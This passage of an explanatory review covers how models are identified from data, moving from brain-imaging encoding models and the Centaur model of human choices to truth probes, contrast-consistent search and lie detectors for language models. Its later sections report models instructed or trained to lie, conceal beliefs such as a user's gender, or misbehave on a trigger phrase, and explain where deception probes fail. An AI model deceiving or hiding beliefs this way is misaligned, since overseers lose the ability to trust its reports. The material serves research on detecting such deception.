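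They also always include the true model among the candidates. In a real study, none of the candidate networks is a human visual system, so the winner can at best be the closest of the available models. Avitan and Golan therefore regard successful recovery as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy comparison. They do not claim that comparisons with brain recordings are equally unreliable, since those data are continuous and have many dimensions.

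One remedy is to choose more informative photographs. If two networks agree on 95 of 100 random triplets, only the other five help distinguish them, so a researcher who looks for such triplets can learn more from far fewer trials. Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte discuss this approach in a review announced in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication*. It uses "controversial stimuli", for which rival models predict different responses.

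### Channels with two peaks

In some brain studies, the researcher's model can determine the shape of the result. A method called the inverted encoding model works like this. The researcher assumes that the visual cortex contains a handful of channels, each of which responds most to one orientation and less to others. The response curves come from the researcher, who usually gives each a single peak, like the curves of real neurons in the visual cortex. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the researcher fits weights that predict each voxel's response from the channels:

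B = RW

R holds the channels' responses to each stimulus, W the fitted weights, and B the voxels' responses. The researcher then takes new scans and uses W to estimate R from B. The recovered curve shows how strongly each channel seems to have responded. Researchers have used such curves to study how attention and working memory change the brain's representation of a stimulus.

Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, showed that the scans cannot determine the shape of the channels. Suppose a voxel's response is 3c₁ + c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the responses of two channels. Replace them with d₁ = c₁ + c₂ and d₂ = c₁ − c₂. The same response is now 2d₁ + d₂. In general, for any invertible table P, we can define new channels and weights

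R′ = RP  
W′ = P⁻¹W

and the predictions stay the same, because R′W′ = RPP⁻¹W = RW. Fitting the new channels by least squares produces these weights automatically. The two models even agree about stimuli that the researcher left out of the training data, so neither held-out scores nor any other comparison of fit can favour one of them. This is Anderson's construction with P as the translation between the two sets of states.

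Gardner and Liu simulated 100 voxels made up of neurons that each preferred a single orientation. They presented eight orientations 27 times each and analysed the results with channels that had two peaks, about 67 degrees apart. The recovered curve had two peaks when there was little noise, though no simulated neuron did, and one peak when there was more noise. A researcher who got these curves from two experimental conditions might conclude that the brain's representation had gone from one peak to two, when only the noise had changed. Channels with random curves fitted the voxels as well as the two-peaked channels did.

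Defenders of the method had already accepted that it does not measure the tuning of single neurons. Sprague and colleagues presented it instead as a way to study "population-level stimulus representations". Gardner and Liu answer that the recovered curve is not a unique description of the population either. Defenders can reply that researchers have to choose the form of any model, and that once they have specified the channels, the scans determine the result. Recordings from animals also give good reasons to prefer channels with one peak.

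This is a fair defence of comparisons between conditions. If the channels stay the same and the curve changes, something in the data must have changed. But the neurons' tuning may not have changed, because noise alone can alter the curve's width and, in the two-peaked example, the number of peaks. And if the evidence for single-peaked channels comes from animal recordings, a single-peaked curve from a human scan doesn't add to it.

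Gardner and Liu also offer a repair, which is to use the fitted model to calculate how probable each orientation is, given the responses of all the voxels. The result has one peak at the correct orientation whether the channels have one peak, two peaks or random shapes, because P cancels out. Researchers can use it to measure how precisely the scans identify the stimulus without claiming anything about the form of the brain's code.

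### Do more neurons prefer horizontal lines?

Natural scenes contain more horizontal and vertical edges than slanted ones, and people judge horizontal and vertical lines more accurately. A visual system might take advantage of the pattern in scenes by building in a prior, an expectation about which orientations are likely before any evidence arrives. Harrison, Bays and Rideaux (2023) tried to find out how neurons implement such a prior in *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system*.

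One study used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, to record from 36 people as they watched striped patterns at random orientations. An inverted encoding model decoded the orientation most accurately and precisely for horizontal patterns. Accuracy and bias varied similarly in data from an earlier experiment with a different task.

Harrison and colleagues responded to the criticism of inverted encoding models by simulating populations of neurons. They connected these with random weights to simulated EEG sensors, ran the same decoder on the output, and checked which population reproduced the human pattern. Neurons with uniform tuning didn't reproduce it, and neither did neurons with narrower tuning around horizontal and vertical. Adding extra neurons that preferred horizontal and vertical came closer, but the resulting pattern was the same for both directions,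 unlike the human one.

Harrison and colleagues then searched through combinations of horizontal and vertical clustering. In the best-matching population, the preference for horizontal was about twice as strong as that for vertical, similar to the ratio in natural scenes. That population also reproduced the three peaks in decoding accuracy across orientations, which they had not used to choose it. They concluded that the tuning of neurons in the visual cortex embeds a prior for natural images.

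The prediction about accuracy is real evidence that their population captures something, and their method is much better than reading tuning directly from a recovered curve. But they searched in detail only among different arrangements of the neurons' preferences, because varying the preferences had looked most promising in the first round. Even if the search found the best arrangement, another kind of population might do as well.

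Wolff and Rademaker (2025), in *Model mimicry limits conclusions about neural tuning*, argued that other tuning patterns can reproduce the same data, and that the method can therefore point to unlikely priors. A simple case shows how different populations can look alike to a sensor. Suppose two neurons respond identically to every orientation, with response f, and reach an EEG sensor with weights w₁ and w₂. The sensor picks up

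w₁f + w₂f = (w₁ + w₂)f

Two neurons with the same preference and weights w₁ and w₂ produce the same signal as one neuron with weight w₁ + w₂. Since nobody knows the weights in a real head, we can't tell from the sensor whether a signal came from two ordinary neurons or one that responds more strongly. If the two neurons' preferences differ slightly, the match is only approximate, but noise in the EEG can hide the difference. An apparent surplus of neurons that prefer horizontal might therefore be an ordinary number of neurons that respond more strongly to it.

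Rideaux, Bays and Harrison (2025) replied to Wolff and Rademaker by defending the original conclusion with data from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They said the MEG data also supported an over-representation of horizontal orientations. These data were new to the dispute, but they describe both the EEG and MEG recordings as re-analysed, so they did not run a new experiment to separate the rival explanations.

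A second kind of recording, MEG, makes it less likely that the horizontal bias is a quirk of one EEG dataset. But it counts against another tuning pattern only if that pattern predicts different MEG results. Like EEG, MEG sums the activity of many neurons with unknown weights, so the two-neuron example also applies to it.

Hays and Soto, in *Leveraging Psychophysics to Infer the Mechanisms of Encoding Change in Vision*, agree with Wolff and Rademaker on this point, and suggest combining brain recordings with measurements of what people can see. They simulated eight ways in which a population of neurons might change, such as stronger responses, narrower tuning, or preferences that move towards one orientation. For each, they calculated the smallest difference in orientation that an observer could detect, at various orientations and levels of visual noise. In these simulations, all the changes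 produced qualitatively different patterns except two, which were stronger responses and narrower tuning among the neurons closest to one orientation.

This approach is promising because shifted preferences and narrower tuning are two of the explanations that Harrison and colleagues wanted to separate. They thought behaviour could not separate them, since both predict the same errors when people estimate an orientation. Detection thresholds under noise may be more informative. However, Hays and Soto assume that the rest of the brain reads the population's activity as well as possible. By Anderson's argument, an observer who reads the same activity less well could show a different pattern of thresholds.

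The problem also affects research on how the brain responds to expected images. Expectation might suppress the neurons that respond most to the expected image, or it might suppress the others and leave a sharper response. *Dampened sensory representations for expected input across the ventral visual stream* found that models of both kinds could match the direction of every effect measured in scans of the visual areas it examined. An effect that seems to favour one explanation may therefore fit the other too, and researchers can't tell until they simulate both.

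### Centaur

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model of human choices. They made it by further training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. They reported that Centaur predicted the choices of held-out participants better than existing cognitive models did, and that it generalised to new cover stories, modified tasks and entirely new kinds of experiment. The further training also made its activations better at predicting human brain activity. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

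Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that accurate predictions did not make Centaur a theory of the mind. Among other problems, they reported that it could recall far longer lists of digits than people can. A model without the human limit presumably doesn't remember digits the way people do.

Model recovery would be a useful test. We could generate millions of choices from a simple cognitive model, train Llama on them in the same way, and compare its predictions with the cognitive model's. If Llama predicted the choices almost as well, we would know that a model trained this way can imitate a process without sharing its form. We should then expect it to predict human choices well, whatever process produces them.

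Binz and colleagues can infer that human choices contain regularities that the cognitive models they tested had missed. Psychologists can look for these regularities in cases where Centaur predicts well and their own theories don't. The result for held-out participants doesn't show that people make choices the way Centaur does. The tests on new kinds of experiment are better evidence for that, because a model that had only learned patterns specific to particular tasks should fail them. But a model that works differently from Centaur might pass them too.

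The critics can infer from the digit lists that Centaur is wrong as an account of human short-term memory, but not that its predictions are unreliable in experiments like those it was trained on, or that it has nothing in common with human thinking on other tasks.

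## Does the probe track the concept its labels name?

Centaur might predict people's choices by tracking something that merely correlates with their reasons. Similarly, a probe can succeed by detecting a different property that correlates with the one its labels name.

### A truth probe that reads familiarity

Suppose we want a linear probe for whether a statement is true. Half of our training statements are true. Of the true ones, 95% are common phrases, such as "the sky is blue", while only 5% of the false ones are. The network has a unit, c, that is 1 for common phrases and −1 for the rest. Another unit, t, is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but it is wrong 10% of the time. If the two units' exceptions are unrelated, the best linear probe is

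score = 2.94c + 2.20t

where a positive score means "true". Each weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that the unit matches the label, which are 19 to 1 for c and 9 to 1 for t. When the units disagree, c wins because its weight is larger. The probe therefore always gives the answer that c would give by itself.

| Test statements | Common phrases among the true | Common phrases among the false | Probe's accuracy | Accuracy of t alone |
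|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 95% | 5% | 95% | 90% |
| Link broken | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Link reversed | 5% | 95% | 5% | 90% |

The last row could consist mostly of obscure facts and popular misconceptions.

Most of the usual checks wouldn't reveal that the probe tracks c instead of t. The probe does well on held-out data from the same source. It has only two weights, so it can't memorise random labels, and its selectivity is high. An untrained network is unlikely to represent which phrases are common, so a probe trained on one would probably do worse. If the network uses c to predict the next word, even intervening on c will change the output. Data in which c and t differ would help. If more than a ninth of the training statements came from the middle row, c would match the labels less than 90% of the time, and the probe would track t.

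The point in the text where a researcher reads the activations can also introduce a confound. Braun, who uses a probe to look for leaked test questions, reads the activations before the answer appears. If he read them after the correct answer, the probe could pick up how well the model predicts that answer. It would then separate seen from unseen questions, but only by detecting the inflated test performance it was supposed to explain.

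### Directions from contrasting prompts

The simplest way to read a concept from a language model is the difference of means, which uses the gap between the average activations for two contrasting sets of texts, A and B, as the probe's weights:

w = (average of h over A) − (average of h over B)

With the true and false statements above, w is 1.8 for c and 1.6 for t, so this method follows familiarity too.

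Better-matched sets can remove some confounds. In representation engineering, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, the researcher can give a model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. The researcher then subtracts one set of activations from the other for each pair and uses the first principal component of the differences as the honesty direction. The statement's topic and familiarity cancel out, but the instructions still differ, so the direction may represent being told to lie.

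Braun cites work of this kind as evidence that such directions are more than correlations, because adding them to the activations changes the model's behaviour as predicted. This supports the claim that the model uses something along them, but a direction that represented the instruction would change the behaviour in the same way.

### Contrast-consistent search

Another drawback of labels is that they record what people think is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's latent knowledge without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

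For each yes-or-no question, they wrote one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". They recorded the activations for both, then subtracted the average for all texts with the same ending, so that the probe could not simply read the last word. A linear probe turned each result into a probability that the text was true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". They trained the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

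[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises uncertainty. For "Are cats mammals?", p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 for both gives 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The method's final probability for "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case.

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can sort the answers into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe by labeling as true whichever group gave the higher accuracy.

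Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were 67.2% accurate, and a linear probe trained on labels was 83.7% accurate. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. That is good evidence that CCS was detecting something other than what the model was about to answer.

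### Negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested an older kind of probe, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on statements labelled true or false. Those probes had done well when tested on the one topic left out of their training. Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on other topics were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer.

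On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the probes' accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general.

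A probe trained only on affirmative sentences might do worse than chance on negated ones. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The product τs is then 1 if the sentence would be true with any "not" removed, and −1 otherwise. Since τ and τs are equal for affirmative sentences, training on these alone, however many there are, can't favor τ over τs. A probe that relies mainly on τs will get negated sentences wrong, because for them τs = −τ.

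Probes can avoid this failure on negations. *Truth is universal*, which responds to Levinstein and Herrmann's result, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy. The failure is therefore better evidence about the earlier probes and their training data than about whether language models represent truth.

### Irrelevant features that satisfy the same loss

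CCS seems better protected against this mistake, because it requires the probe's answer to flip when the statement does. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that many other features meet this requirement. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter "e". Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

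[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

so this probe is perfect by the standard of CCS. The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by asking the model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. CCS probes were then no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

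This result also depended on the network's activations. "Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so a probe that used only a signal for that word would give p⁺ and p⁻ the same value, and the loss would penalise it. To get a low loss, a linear probe needs the activations to contain the product of that signal and the one for whether the text ends in "positive" or "negative", just as it needed the product ab in the lamp network. Chinchilla's activations evidently contain such a product, even though it has no obvious use.

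In a second experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character, Alice. The CCS probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and did badly on the reviews. This result is harder to dismiss as a trick, because whether Alice would agree with a statement flips when the statement is negated, just as its truth does. In a third experiment, the prompts described only Alice's general attitude, but almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the texts that attitude concerned. A language model has to keep track of what many people think to predict what they will write, so consistency can't single out what the model itself represents as true.

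The experiments don't show that CCS usually fails. It classified reviews well without the insertions, and the prompts in the second experiment described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. With another model, the effect was as clear only after she repeated her opinion several times. But Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made much the same predictions as principal component analysis of the same pairs, which doesn't use the consistency loss, so its successes may come mostly from pairing the texts. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within each pair, but as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, the next most prominent one isn't necessarily knowledge.

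### Transfer, intervention and belief

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark give the strongest reply to these objections. In 2023 they reported that truth directions learned from one set of simple statements also separated true from false statements in sets with different topics and structures. When they shifted a model's activations along such a direction, the model treated false statements as true, and true ones as false. A confound could explain both results only if it accompanied truth in every dataset and also controlled whether the model treated a statement as true.

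Familiarity might fail that test, but common opinion is hard to exclude. In sets of simple, uncontroversial statements, the true statements are also the ones most people would call true. A direction that tracks common opinion would therefore also transfer between such sets and steer the model's judgments. To separate truth from common opinion, researchers need statements that most people get wrong but the model can be expected to get right.

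Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what more we should ask of a state before calling it a belief. They are looking for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model draws on when deciding what to write. They propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

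- *Accuracy*: the tag is generally right about matters on which we would expect the model to be informed.
- *Coherence*: the tags of logically related sentences fit together, so that a sentence and its negation don't both count as true.
- *Uniformity*: the same kind of tag works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the tag affects the model's output, which is close to one of Harding's conditions.

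The earlier evidence covers only some of these criteria. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were fairly accurate and worked across topics, but gave incoherent results for statements and their negations. CCS enforces one kind of coherence, but Alice's opinions have it too. Marks and Tegmark's results address accuracy, uniformity and use for simple statements.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. On this view, a readable internal representation might be enough for a belief, but it wouldn't be necessary. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require such a representation. They look inside language models because we learn less from a model's behaviour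 than from a person's, but can examine a model's internal states far more easily than a person's.

### Apollo's deception probe

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and deception doesn't require a false statement. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that were not false, so even a perfect probe for falsehood would miss those cases.

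*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a linear probe for strategic deception that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. Each training text pairs an instruction to be honest or deceptive with a factual statement that stops five words before its end. The probe learns to distinguish the two kinds of instruction using the activations on the last five tokens. To score a new reply, it averages its output over the reply's tokens. The researcher sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary chat replies.

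Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at this threshold. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the study, they found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score for each reply. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies on a roleplaying dataset. The correction changes only the threshold, so it doesn't affect how well the probe ranks lies above honest replies.

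### Scores on new kinds of lie

Later tests were less favourable. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models told because of a prompt or further training. According to Cooney and colleagues, Apollo's probe was close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings, and researchers at Anthropic found that similar probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that detectors often fail to transfer between types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

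Cooney and colleagues compared two settings. In the first, they asked 31 open models trivia questions that each model could normally answer, with various instructions to lie or be honest. In the second, they used 13 models that they had trained to hide something. For example, some assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table compares the trained models with the models they were built from. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the lies classified as lies and the honest replies classified as honest. AUROC is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest reply. Random guessing gives 0.5 on both.

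| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe looks useless on trained lies by balanced accuracy but moderately good by the other measure. A detector that clears 99% of honest replies and catches 5% of lies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it tends to score lies higher than honest replies. The probe therefore fails partly because its threshold, set on ordinary chat, is wrong for these models.

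Cooney and colleagues tested whether training had caused the drop by telling an ordinary model to keep the gender secret, without training it to. Apollo's probe did badly here too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.68. It had been trained on statements about the world, and a denial of knowledge may look different inside the model. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.9, so training probably caused its lower scores on the trained models.

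Two other papers offer evidence of something more general. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe only on lies in English and reports that it separated lies from honest replies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The prompts that asked for lies were longer, so *Rift* repeated the test with the honest prompts padded to the same length, and the results were mixed across model families. Padding also doesn't change what the instructions mean, so the probe may have found a direction for "I was told to lie" instead of one for lying, and either should carry over from English to Russian equally well.

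*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built probes for 16 types of deception. For 8 of the types, the matching probe was among the three best at detecting that type, compared with about 3 expected if the probes were ranked at random. But several types, including forgery and hoaxes, were easy for many of the probes to detect. The paper suggests that they share a signal of deceptive intent, but calls for stronger causal evidence to separate this signal from those specific to each type.

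### Were they lies?

These scores mean little if the labels are wrong. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), one Liars' Bench setting counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This rules out simple ignorance as the cause of the wrong answer, but it assumes the model's belief stays the same when the instructions change.

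Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that a probe always tracks the concept its labels name. When they told the model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to convince otherwise, and they think its belief may really have changed. If so, calling itself Qwen was an honest mistake rather than a lie. In other tests the model may be playing a part, like an author who writes a lying character without lying to the reader. For example, when Gemini was cast as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, it assured the President that all was well, in prose with stage directions.

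Some false answers may also be reflexes. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any view about what they believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be aiming to mislead her. To show that deception is strategic, a researcher has to change what the listener seems to believe and see whether the model adapts.

Cooney and colleagues tried to show that their models held the beliefs they denied. They kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the belief, then looked for the belief's effects on other tasks. For example, a model that secretly assumes the user is a woman should use feminine forms when translating her words into French. On tasks of this kind, the models built on Qwen 3.6 acted on the hidden gender 78% of the time. This is better evidence of belief than most earlier studies had, but selecting replies this way favours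 detectors that read the reasoning. A language-model judge that could read it had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies.

They also checked a Liars' Bench setting in which models are under pressure to answer hazardous science questions wrongly. Another model disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the replies marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77 against these labels.

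### A useful detector or a representation of deception

A probe can help find lies even if it doesn't track deception itself. Suppose a model produces 100,000 replies, of which 100 are lies, and a probe flags 73% of the lies and 1% of the honest replies. It then flags 73 lies and 999 honest replies. Only about 7% of the flagged replies are lies, but a reviewer who reads those 1,072 replies instead of all 100,000 will find most of the lies. It doesn't matter whether the probe tracks deceptive intent, an instruction to lie or general misbehaviour, as long as what it tracks is linked to lying in the same way in the replies under review.

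Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors and consider it plausible. Their strong hope is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that it has no hidden goal. They think this is far beyond current methods.

Showing that a model represents deception requires evidence other than a detector's score, which can mislead in both directions. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that simple probes could catch models trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger phrase, but Smith and colleagues point out that these models may only have been acting by reflex. A model could also deceive regularly without having any one internal state for a probe to find. They compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. The program may find each one by searching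 through possible moves, without representing the concept of a discovered attack.

The most informative cases separate lying from whatever usually goes with it. A probe that tracks deception should flag a model that lied without being told to, but not one that was told to lie and answered honestly. If changing the state the probe reads stopped the model from lying but not from following other instructions, we would have much stronger reason to say that the state represents deception.
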